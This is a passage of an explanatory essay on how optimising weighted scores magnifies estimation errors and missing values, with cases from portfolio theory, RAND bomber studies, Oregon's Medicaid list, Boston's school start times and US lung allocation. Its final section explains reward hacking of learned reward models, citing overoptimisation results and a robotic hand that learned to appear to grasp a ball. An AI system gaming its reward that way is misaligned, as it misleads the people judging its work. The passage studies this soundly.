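These companies measure an outcome, such as clicks, and know how precise the measurement is, but nobody has a record of true promotion scores. The nearest substitute would be to have several people score each norm separately. Their disagreement on the same norm would suggest the size of the error, and any further variation between norms would suggest the spread of true scores. For the French consultation site's 1,411 proposals and ten values, three scorers would have to assign 42,330 scores in total.

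This would still miss errors that all the scorers share, such as misreading what a norm requires. It would also count real moral disagreement as error. If the estimated error is too small, *b* is too large and the winner's score stays inflated.

### Investors and their optimisers

This problem is best documented in investment. In *mean-variance optimisation*, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's expected return, how much that return varies and how the assets move together. An optimiser then finds the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given level of risk.

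In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), Michaud argued that the main problem with portfolio optimisation is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in the estimates. An asset with an overestimated return gets too much of the money. He put this more harshly in *Efficient Asset Management* (1998): "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". In the 1989 paper, he also warned that an unconstrained optimiser could do worse than dividing the money equally, but he still thought optimisation was better than many ad hoc methods at combining an investor's goals, constraints and information.

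In *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies*, Black and Litterman (1991) of Goldman Sachs ran an optimiser on data for shares, bonds and currencies in seven countries. When they used past average returns as estimates of future ones and banned *short selling* (betting on a fall in price, which appears as a negative holding), the optimiser chose only two of the 14 share and bond markets and put 88.8% of the portfolio in Japanese bonds.

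They then started from a balanced portfolio and changed two estimates slightly. The investor now expected US share prices to rise by 2.7% over three months instead of 3.3%, and the yield on US bonds to fall by a hundredth of a percentage point instead of rising by the same amount.

| Share of the portfolio | Before the change | After the change | After the change, with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
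| US bonds | 16.3% | 112.9% | 67.0% |
| US shares | 29.7% | -30.6% | 3.3% |
| Canadian bonds | 1.4% | -42.4% | 1.7% |

The investor had no opinion about Canadian bonds, but the optimiser bet heavily against them anyway.

Black and Litterman's remedy resembles shrinkage. They start from the returns that would make investors collectively willing to hold all existing assets. *Global Portfolio Optimization* (1992), their article on the same method, calls these returns neutral starting points. The investor's opinions then move the estimates away from these returns, and more confident opinions move them further. An opinion about one asset also adjusts the estimates for related assets, which is why the bet against Canadian bonds disappears. The portfolio in the third column looks more sensible, but that isn't evidence of higher returns.

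Norm selection has no market price to use as a starting point. Existing law could serve as one, since it reflects many past decisions, but using it would build in whatever injustices it contains.

*On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means* (Best and Grauer, 1991) shows that, when short selling is banned, slightly raising one asset's expected return can drive half of the assets out of a portfolio while hardly changing the portfolio's expected return and risk. An investor may not care about such a change, but people do care which of two sets of rules they live under, even if the two have nearly the same total score.

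### Can optimisers beat equal shares?

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. Each model used past returns to choose a portfolio, and the researchers judged that portfolio on later returns. None of the models consistently beat equal shares, even though many corrected for estimation error. The researchers calculated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, an optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better.

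Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. The table shows some of their results, as monthly Sharpe ratios, for models that used ten years of past returns. A Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility, so higher is better. The "hindsight" column shows what the optimiser could have achieved if it had been given the returns in advance.

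| Data | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised | Optimised with shrunk estimates | Optimised without short selling | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| US market and two factors | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
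| The same groups and three factors | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Optimisation always looked best in hindsight but did worse in practice. The gap is partly due to the optimizer's curse and partly to trading costs and changing markets. Shrinking the estimates helped only a little in all six cases, and banning short selling helped more in the first four.

The plain optimiser did clearly worse than equal shares on the industry data and clearly better on the last set. Its other four differences from equal shares were too small to rule out chance. More models beat equal shares than in the 2009 study, but none did so on every dataset and measure.

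Other researchers dispute the lesson. Kirby and Ostdiek replied in 2012 that the 2009 design put optimisation at a disadvantage, and *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) also reports this objection. Kritzman dismissed "error maximization" as hype in 2006, and Michaud, who runs a firm that sells a rival method, defended the idea in a 2019 comment. *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (Grauer, 2009) argues that extreme portfolios result more from missing constraints than from errors in the estimates. The results without short selling give this some support, as does Dantzig's computed diet, which included 500 gallons of vinegar.

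But constraints and corrections for error are hard to separate. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a proof that, when an optimiser minimises risk, banning short selling has the same effect as shrinking some of the risk estimates. A constraint can therefore improve the result even if it would be a mistake with perfect information. The review also cautions that a portfolio split equally among assets can beat an optimiser's and still be far from the best one available.

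### Crude weights can predict well

Some well-known research on simple scoring is more encouraging. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared formulas for predicting outcomes such as students' grades, some with weights fitted to data and others with cruder weights, such as equal ones. The crude weights often predicted about as well, as long as someone had chosen relevant predictors and knew whether each should count for or against.

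Equal weights can give nearly the same results as the right weights. If two unrelated predictors vary equally and the right weights are 2 and 1, a formula that weights them equally still has a correlation of 0.95 with the right one. Fitted weights also contain errors, because they come from limited data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that equal weights are best for combining forecasts exactly when each forecast's errors overlap with the whole group's errors to the same degree.

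Dawes's finding that fitted weights are hardly better than equal ones is a reasonable defence of hand-assigned weights when the aim is to rank ordinary cases. There, it makes little sense to argue over whether safety should weigh 2 or 2.3. A solver's task is different because its answer depends on the few options with the highest scores, rather than on the average performance by which predictors are judged.

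Suppose someone scores 1,000 norms on one value and gets 999 of them right. Those 999 scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The other norm totally demotes the value, but the scorer forgets the minus sign and enters 1 instead of −1. The correlation between the entered scores and the true ones is still about 0.97, and a reviewer who checks ten norms at random has a 99% chance of missing the mistake. But if the solver can choose only one norm, it will almost certainly choose the mis-scored one.

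More options make this worse, because they bring more chances for a large error, and a better solver is more likely to find one. Dawes's formulas could also be checked against the students' actual grades, while promotion scores have no such check. The same difference between predicting well and choosing well arises when an AI system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

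### Promotion scores without error bars

In both the 2018 and 2023 norm-selection programs, decision makers enter single numbers with no indication of how sure they are, so a confident 0.4 and a guess of 0.4 have the same effect on the result.

In the litter game, the duty to clear litter in one's way won with a total of 0.3, and the duty to clear all litter in sight came second with 0. Suppose each promotion score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Civility has a weight of 2, so its errors count double, and the error in the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 0.63, twice the winning margin. Without any other information about the norms, there is about a one in three chance that the second duty is really better.

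Steep weights make errors on the top-ranked values matter more. With ten ranked values under the doubling rule, the top value has a weight of 512, so overestimating a norm's score on it by 0.2 adds about 102 points. Fully promoting all six of the lowest-ranked values would add only 63. The scorers would therefore do better to spend their time checking the top value's scores than perfecting the rest.

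Researchers can at least measure part of the error in simulated scores. Montes and Sierra averaged each tax system's score over 500 runs, which reduced the random error to about 1/22 of that in a single run. More runs would reduce it further, but wouldn't correct a mistake in the model of how taxpayers behave.

### Random numbers in the weights

The 2018 program also adds noise, because Serramia and colleagues built each value's weight from a random draw plus the weights of the values ranked just below it. As in the border example, these tie-breaking draws can change which norms the solver chooses. With two ranked values and uniform draws, the higher value has more than 11 times the weight of the lower one in 5% of runs, and less than 1.1 times its weight in another 5%.

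When a society prefers two values equally, the program tosses a coin to decide which one to rank first, then calculates the weights as if the society had really preferred it. Serramia and colleagues present this as fair to both values, but it is fair only over many runs, and a country enacts the result of just one. In half of all runs, one of the two values has at least twice the weight of the other.

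Suppose a society values privacy and thrift equally, and two norms conflict. One promotes only privacy, by 0.9, and the other promotes only thrift, by 0.6. With equal weights, the privacy norm would always win. In the 2018 program, the thrift norm wins if the coin favours thrift (a 1 in 2 chance) and thrift's draw is more than half of privacy's (a 3 in 4 chance), so it wins in three runs out of eight. An official who preferred the thrift norm would have a 61% chance of getting it within two runs.

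Each random draw affects every norm that serves the same value, so these errors favour whole groups of norms, while scoring errors favour individual ones. Scoring the norms more carefully wouldn't help, but a program can easily fix the problem by using fixed weights and adding random amounts too small to outweigh any real difference in the scores. The 2023 program uses no random draws.

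## What happened when public bodies let scores decide?

Public bodies were choosing policies by written objectives long before anyone wrote a norm-selection program. Four American cases, from military planning, health insurance, schools and organ transplants, show what can go wrong outside a toy example. Only the school case used an optimisation program to produce its answer. In the other three, analysts scored and ranked the options, which is enough to cause the same faults.

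When people reject the best-scoring answer, the fault may lie in a score, a weight, an omitted value, or the way the institution reached its decision. The people involved often disagreed about which.

### The cheapest way to bomb a target

RAND is a research organisation that began as an adviser to the US Air Force. Around 1950, a RAND team led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson compared a great many possible bomber fleets to find the one that would do the most damage to Soviet targets for a given budget. The analysis favoured large numbers of cheap turboprop aircraft over fewer, faster jets, because the turboprops could swamp the enemy's defences and losing many of them didn't cost much.

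The budget was in dollars, so a lost bomber counted only as its replacement cost, and the deaths of its crew added nothing. Air Force officers, many of them pilots, objected strongly, and the Air Force kept buying jets.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the same money buys either 400 cheap bombers, which destroy 100 targets and lose 300 aircraft, or 100 jets, which destroy 90 targets and lose 30. The cheap bombers do more damage per dollar, so the criterion selects them. But destroying the ten extra targets means losing 270 more crews, or 27 per target, and a commander who saw that figure might well choose the jets.

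The fault was a missing value, and it led RAND's economists to study how analysts choose their objectives. Charles Hitch, who headed the economics department, took up the problem in *Sub-optimization in Operations Problems* (1953). An analyst nearly always solves one piece of a larger problem, such as which bomber to buy, and needs a criterion for that piece. Hitch called this sub-optimisation. He thought it was unavoidable, but warned that a criterion that looks sensible for the piece can work against the larger aim, and that an analyst who calculates exactly with the wrong criterion is solving the wrong problem.

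Adding a price for each crew member would have repaired the formula, but someone would have had to defend that price. Hitch and his colleague Roland McKean later recommended showing such effects beside the total when analysts had no acceptable way to convert them into money. The commander then sees "ten more targets, 270 more crews" and makes the judgement personally.

RAND's later work on bombers also covered a broader problem. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) studied where to base the bombers, taking into account logistics costs, the vulnerability of the bases, and probable losses in the air and on the ground.

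### A capped tooth and an ectopic pregnancy

In the late 1980s, Oregon's Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes, left many poor residents with no cover. The state decided to insure all of them and pay for this by dropping the least valuable treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

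For its first draft, in 1990, the commission ranked each treatment by this formula:

rating = cost / (benefit × years the benefit lasts)

The benefit was the average improvement in a patient's health on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The commission took the values of health states from a telephone survey of Oregon residents. A low rating meant that a year of full health cost little, so the lowest ratings came first.

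David Hadorn, a physician, published some of the figures in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The figures for tooth capping and surgery for ectopic pregnancy became famous. Dentists cap a tooth when decay has reached, or nearly reached, the pulp. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo has implanted outside the womb, where it can cause fatal bleeding.

| | Capping a tooth | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy |
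|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Years it lasts | 4 | 48 |
| Cost | $38.10 | $4,015 |
| Published rating | 117.6 | 117.8 |
| Place on the list | 371 | 372 |

For the surgery, 0.71 × 48 is about 34 years of full health, and $4,015 / 34.08 is $117.8 a year. For the tooth, 0.08 × 4 is 0.32 of a year, and $38.10 / 0.32 is about $119. The tooth's published rating of 117.6 is slightly lower, presumably because the commission used a less rounded benefit. The order of the two treatments depends on that rounding. Benefits of 0.075 and 0.085 both round to 0.08, but the first would give the tooth a rating of 127 and the second would give it 112.

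The surgery does about a hundred times as much good per patient as capping a tooth, but it costs about a hundred times as much. Oregon could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and under the formula those caps are worth nearly as much as the woman's life. Similarly, splints for painful jaw joints ranked one place above removing an inflamed appendix.

These rankings alone didn't deny anyone an operation. If the money had reached place 372, Oregon would have paid for both the tooth and the surgery. But few people would accept a budget that covered the tooth and ran out before the surgery.

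#### Bad data or a bad principle?

Hadorn argued that the principle of cost-effectiveness was itself at fault, because it has no place for the strong duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, which ethicists call the *rule of rescue*. In his view, better data would not have helped, because the formula was adding up the wrong thing.

Tammy Tengs and others blamed the data instead. If the estimates of cost and benefit were poor enough, the draft list was not a fair test of ranking by cost-effectiveness.

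The figures for tooth capping give this second view some support. A benefit of 0.32 of a year means that capping a tooth is worth as much as 117 extra days of life in full health, which seems far too generous for a treatment with such modest effects. If the true figure were 12 days, the rating would be about ten times higher, and tooth capping would fall a long way down the list under the same principle.

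But correcting the data would only change the number of capped teeth needed to match the operation. With a benefit of 12 days, it would take a little over a thousand instead of 105. Someone who thinks that no number of teeth is worth a life will object to both figures. I think the list looked absurd because of the bad data, but a good list would still have upset people for the reason Hadorn gives. The same trade-off lets a solver choose many mediocre norms over an excellent one.

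The commission moved closer to Hadorn's position when it revised the list. It stopped using cost-effectiveness as the main basis and sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, with those that save a life and restore full health near the top. It then ranked treatments by benefit within each category and moved individual items by hand where the result still looked wrong. The 1991 list ranked more than 700 pairs of conditions and treatments.

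Ranking by category first is close to a lexicographic order, and it protected life-saving surgery in the same way that the 2020 norm-selection method protected free movement. But because of the adjustments by hand, an outsider could no longer rebuild the list from a formula, so it became harder to tell which placements followed from evidence and which from the commissioners' judgement.

In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan because the survey's values for states of health might undervalue the lives of disabled people and so conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Respondents who have never used a wheelchair, for example, may rate life in one much lower than wheelchair users do. Oregon revised the method, and the government approved the plan in 1993.

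Publishing the list made its faults easy to find, since people didn't need training in economics to object to dental treatment ranking above life-saving surgery. It also drew national outrage to Oregon, which was insuring more people, while other states had removed thousands of families from Medicaid with little protest. Those families lost coverage for ectopic pregnancy surgery too, but removing them didn't produce a table that newspapers could print.

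### Boston's buses and bedtimes

In Boston, a single school bus can serve up to three schools in a morning, so the schools start at staggered times, mostly around 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. In 2017 this left 33% of elementary students finishing after 4:00 and 74% of high school students starting before 8:00, which is too early for most teenagers to get enough sleep. A 1990 policy was supposed to rotate the schools through the three start times every five years, but nobody enforced it, and the timetable had hardly changed since.

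A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had just helped the district take 50 buses off the road by improving the routes. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes how the team then chose start times for all 125 schools. Even with only three possible times for each school, there are more than 10⁵⁹ timetables.

Their program assigns a penalty to each possible start time for each school, and another to each pair of start times for each pair of schools, because two schools can share a bus only if their times fit together. As in norm selection, the objective is a weighted sum, here with one weight for each of the district's aims.

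The problem is too large to solve exactly, so the program starts with some timetable and improves it in steps. It picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements.

#### A proxy that called for more buses

Working out every bus route for every timetable would take far too long, so the team needed a proxy for transport costs. They measured how easily a bus could finish a trip for one school and go straight to a trip for another, and added this up over all pairs of schools. When the program maximised this total, it moved too many schools out of the early and late slots, which increased the number of buses.

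To see why in a simplified case, suppose there are 90 bus trips, each bus can make one trip in each of three time slots, and two trips fit together if they are in neighbouring slots.

| Trips in the early, middle and late slots | Pairs that fit together | Buses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 × 30 + 30 × 30 = 1,800 | 30 |
| 22, 45, 23 | 22 × 45 + 45 × 23 = 2,025 | 45 |

A trip in the middle slot has neighbours on both sides, so putting more trips there creates more pairs. This improves the proxy by an eighth but increases the fleet by half. It is a specification exploit, and Bertsimas and colleagues corrected it by adding a term that spreads out the start times.

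They could catch the error because their routing program calculated how many buses a timetable really needed, but they had no similar program to calculate how much trouble the timetable would cause a family.

#### What the district asked for

The district had tried to measure what families wanted. In a survey, parents and staff scored every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. Parents' answers counted twice as much as staff answers.

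The rescaling removes differences in how people use the scale, but also in how much they care. A parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start and a parent who would merely dislike it can both end up with a 0. The response rate was also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students.

The main finding was that people disagreed, even within the same school. Raising the average preference score slightly would have taken dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore turned to broader aims from its consultations. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00, better times for schools with many special-needs students, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted the result to be equitable.

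The plan did very well on these measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The 2019 manuscript estimated that the plan would free as much as $18 million for classrooms. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020) put the saving at $12 million a year in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account written with two district officials.

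The Boston School Committee approved the new policy unanimously in December 2017. When the district published each school's times, WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would change theirs, and that some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15. The median change was one hour. According to the office of Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, 17 elementary schools would move by two hours or more.

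#### Sixteen days

Families objected at once, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). A child who starts school at 7:15 is out by early afternoon and then needs looking after. One parent calculated that after-school care for two children at a local YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

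The district's equity analysis had found no connection between the changes and race or income. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, replied that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. Both statements can be true, because the analysis measured who would get which change, while the NAACP was talking about how hard the same change would be for different families.

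On 22 December, 16 days after the committee's vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the schedule would have met its academic goals but admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

Unlike the bus proxy, the plan's score reflected a change the district stood by as an aim, because high school students really would have started later. But the stated aims left out how much each school's start time would change. The program could have included this. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for moving a school away from its current time among the possibilities they explored with the district, and say that the penalty can take any form. If it rises with the square of the change, for example, a two-hour move counts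 as much as four one-hour moves.

Without a penalty for change, a program will move a school's start time by an hour for a tiny improvement elsewhere, just as it will close a programme for a gain of half a percent. Some of Boston's 105 changes may have achieved very little. The district could have found out by adding a small penalty for each change, running the program again, and counting how many schools kept their existing times. Wu proposed a firmer limit, that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which would also have been easy to add as a constraint.

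But a heavy penalty for change protects whoever benefits from the current timetable. In Boston, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Such a penalty would have preserved those differences. The protests came from people who stood to lose, and the Boston Teachers Union pointed out that withdrawing the new schedule was bad news for schools that finished after 4:10 and for families who had welcomed later high school starts.

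#### Was it the formula or the process?

In their 2019 account, the researchers treat the protests mainly as new information for the model. They call the families' concerns legitimate and propose adding them as further objectives. They also hope such methods will let leaders decide by an agreed standard rather than by "the political whims of special interest groups". The 2020 paper is plainer, and attributes the failure to the size of the changes and opposition from schools that would have lost out.

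Adding objectives would have helped, but the district first had to learn how much disruption mattered. It had reached about 10,000 people and held 17 community meetings. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the consultation had not made clear how the shifts would change students' schedules, and families could not try out the model. Parents could agree that teenagers need more sleep and still object to collecting a six-year-old at two o'clock.

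Another comment from The Regulatory Review argues that the algorithm became a scapegoat for a disruptive reform. This is partly right. If buses are scarce and high schools move out of the early slots, other schools have to move into them, so a committee working by hand would have had to disappoint someone too. But it would probably have moved fewer schools at once, because redesigning 125 timetables that way is so hard.

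I would therefore put most of the blame on the decision process, and the rest on the missing value that a better process would have revealed. The weights and scores were published in a form that only specialists could follow, and they did little to expose the problem. It became clear from a list of schools with their old and new times. If the district had circulated that list as a draft before the vote, it would have received the same complaints in time to change the objective. INFORMS (2022) reports that two of the Boston researchers later helped build a start-time model for San Francisco, but that school districts still seldom put such work into practice.

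### Half a point for blood type

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. The rules come from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which manages the national waiting list. Until March 2023, the system offered lungs to one category of patient after another, and patients with the same blood type as the donor generally came before those whose type was merely compatible. OPTN then replaced the categories with a single score out of 100. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, gives all the weights:

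| What earns points | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being a child | 20 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 |
| Ease of travel | 5 |
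| Closeness to the donor | 5 |

The score is another weighted sum, in which each patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each line.

Blood type matters because patients with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors, while patients of any type can accept type O lungs. The old categories had kept most of these lungs for type O patients. The new score removed this priority so that a very sick patient of another type could come first, and its points for blood type were meant to keep the competition fair.

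Three months later, OPTN compared the new system with the three months before it in a monitoring report. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type had risen. About half the patients on the list had type O, but their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

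#### Why five points became half a point

The maximum of 5 points was reserved for a patient who could accept no donor at all. If *p* is the share of donors that a patient's blood type rules out, the points were

5 × (100^*p* − 1) / 99

This curve is nearly flat at first and very steep towards the end. OPTN used the same curve for antibodies and height, where some patients are incompatible with almost every donor, and it wanted to give those patients the largest boost. But blood type never rules out more than about half of donors. At *p* = 0.5, the formula gives (10 − 1) / 99, or about 9% of the maximum, so a type O patient got 0.455 points.

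A type A patient got 0.0455 points, so type O gave an advantage of about 0.41 points out of 100 over type A. The published weight and the multiplication were both correct, but anyone who read "blood type: 5" and assumed that it counted as much as height was misled, because a weight's effect depends on the range of scores it multiplies.

To give type O patients 5 points on the old curve, OPTN would have had to raise the blood-type weight to about 55, leaving 45 points for everything else. Swanner reports that analysts tried weights of up to 20% and found that changing the curve generally worked better, because it helped type O patients without raising overall deaths on the waiting list.

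#### A simulation of impossible transplants

The committee that designed the score had considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because simulations in 2021 had predicted that type O patients would get more transplants under every version of the new score. The committee thought more points would give them an unfair advantage.

When the real results came in, staff at the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients found that their simulations had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. No surgeon would perform the extra type O transplants the simulations had predicted. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains that the real allocation system screened out donors with incompatible blood types, so no patient was offered the wrong lungs because of the error.

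The curve produced scores that were too low for type O, and a separate error in the model of the world hid the consequences. Simulated promotion scores could fail in the same way.

The points for each blood type had been public from the start, and the arithmetic was simple (0.455 divided by 5). But the committee had a simulation that seemed to show that these points were enough. Only a count of actual transplants revealed the problem. The committee had included that count in its monitoring plan before the launch because it wanted to watch access by blood type closely.

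#### The correction

Explicit scores made the repair fast. Eleven candidate curves went to the committee's leaders, all with the maximum left at 5 points, and six of them reached the full committee. It chose one that first divides *p* by 0.5002, the highest value that any blood type reaches, so that type O gets the full 5 points. It then applies a gentler curve:

5 × (25^(*p* / 0.5002) − 1) / 24

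| Blood type | Share of donors ruled out | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 14% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 38% | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| O | 50% | 0.46 | 5.00 |

The advantage of type O over type A rose from 0.41 points to 4.70. Medical urgency can earn up to 25 points, but 95% of transplant recipients had no more than about 2.4 urgency points when they received their lungs. A type O patient now gets about twice that for blood type alone, although the table of weights still makes urgency look five times as important.

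The committee rejected a straight line in place of the curve because lungs would have had to travel farther. The median distance between donor and recipient hospitals had already risen from 193 to 359 nautical miles under the new score. The committee's analysts estimated that it would reach 409 with the chosen curve and 467 with the straight line. The committee also rejected two proposals to set the type O points from current urgency scores, since those scores would change and the committee would be "chasing" them.

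OPTN published the proposal on 24 August 2023 and allowed two weeks for comments. The board approved it on 22 September, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). It took effect five days later, less than seven months after the original launch.

#### Did the correction work?

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared the six and a half months before and after the correction, adjusting for differences between patients such as how sick they were and where they were listed. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%) but was still the lowest of any blood type. It went from 40% to 52% of the pre-correction rate for type A patients.

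The researchers also estimated what would have happened if OPTN had used the corrected points from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, and 4.6 fewer of them would have died. Among patients with types A and B, there would have been 4.8 more deaths, so total deaths would have stayed at about 105. Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but if it is roughly right, the correction made the system fairer without saving lives overall, and the number of deaths alone would not have justified it.

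The correction also had an effect that nobody had asked for. Tall patients get lungs faster than short ones, and this gap narrowed even though OPTN hadn't changed the points for height. Patients at the 75th percentile of height on the list had received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of those at the 25th percentile, and the ratio fell to 1.42. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one part of a composite score changes the influence of all the others, sometimes in a surprising direction.

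Despite the fault in its blood type points, the new score was better than the old categories at identifying the sickest patients. Lyden and colleagues quote an unadjusted comparison from OPTN's own monitoring, in which waiting-list deaths among type O patients fell by about 32% when the score replaced the categories, even though their transplant rate fell by about 15%. ConsultantLive (2025) also reports a conference study in which fewer of the most seriously ill patients died waiting.

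Researchers have since found further problems of the same kind. Blood type and height earn points separately, but a patient has to match a donor on both. Someone who could accept half of all donors by blood type and a fifth by size may match only a tenth overall. MLO (2024) describes a proposal to score each combination of blood type and height by the supply of organs that would suit it.

The other weights are also still in dispute. According to RT Magazine, modelling suggests that a recent amendment giving more weight to closeness would reduce access to donors in every region and could displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients. It would also push hard-to-match patients, including those with type O blood, further down the list, because their 5 points for blood type would stay the same while patients closer to the donor could earn more. OPTN plans to use versions of the score for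 all organs (Medical Xpress, 2024), so other committees will have to choose their own curves and weights.

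## How are learned rewards exploited?

Developers who train a language model to give helpful answers usually can't write down every curve and weight in a score, as the lung committee could, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Instead, they ask people to compare answers and then fit a scoring function to those comparisons. A *learned reward* is a scoring function fitted to data, such as human judgements, and then used to train or select an AI system's behaviour. AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* for a specification exploit of any reward, learned or hand-written.

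### From comparisons to a score

A *reward model* is a program, often itself a language model, that reads a question and an answer and returns one number. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' scores predicts which answer a person will prefer:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A over B is 73%. If A scores 3 and B still scores 1, the probability is 88%. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time so that the choices people made become more probable. The fitted model can score answers that nobody has rated.

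Nobody sets a weight for accuracy or politeness. If the people in the sample tended to prefer longer answers, length will probably raise the score, even if they preferred those answers for the information in them.

Developers then optimise the score in one of two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. This is much like norm selection, because the program chooses from a fixed list. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After many rounds, the language model can produce answers that it would almost never have written at the start.

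### The true score rises, then falls

The best-known measurements of what happens next come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking how good the answers really were as optimisation continued would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to fit smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

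The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's answers. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The numbers *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. Roughly, *α* sets how fast the answers improve at first, and *β* sets how fast the improvement wears off.

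The first formula peaks where its derivative is zero, at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.2 for *β*, the best of 16 answers has a gold score of 0.99. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, so a developer who generated 43 times as many answers as the peak requires would get a worse one. Halving *β* would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

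Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower *β*. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

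The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, answers with better proxy scores would still be better on average, so a fall in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the comparison data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

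The experiment also leaves out human raters' mistakes, because it treats the gold model's preferences as the truth. Real raters can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball.

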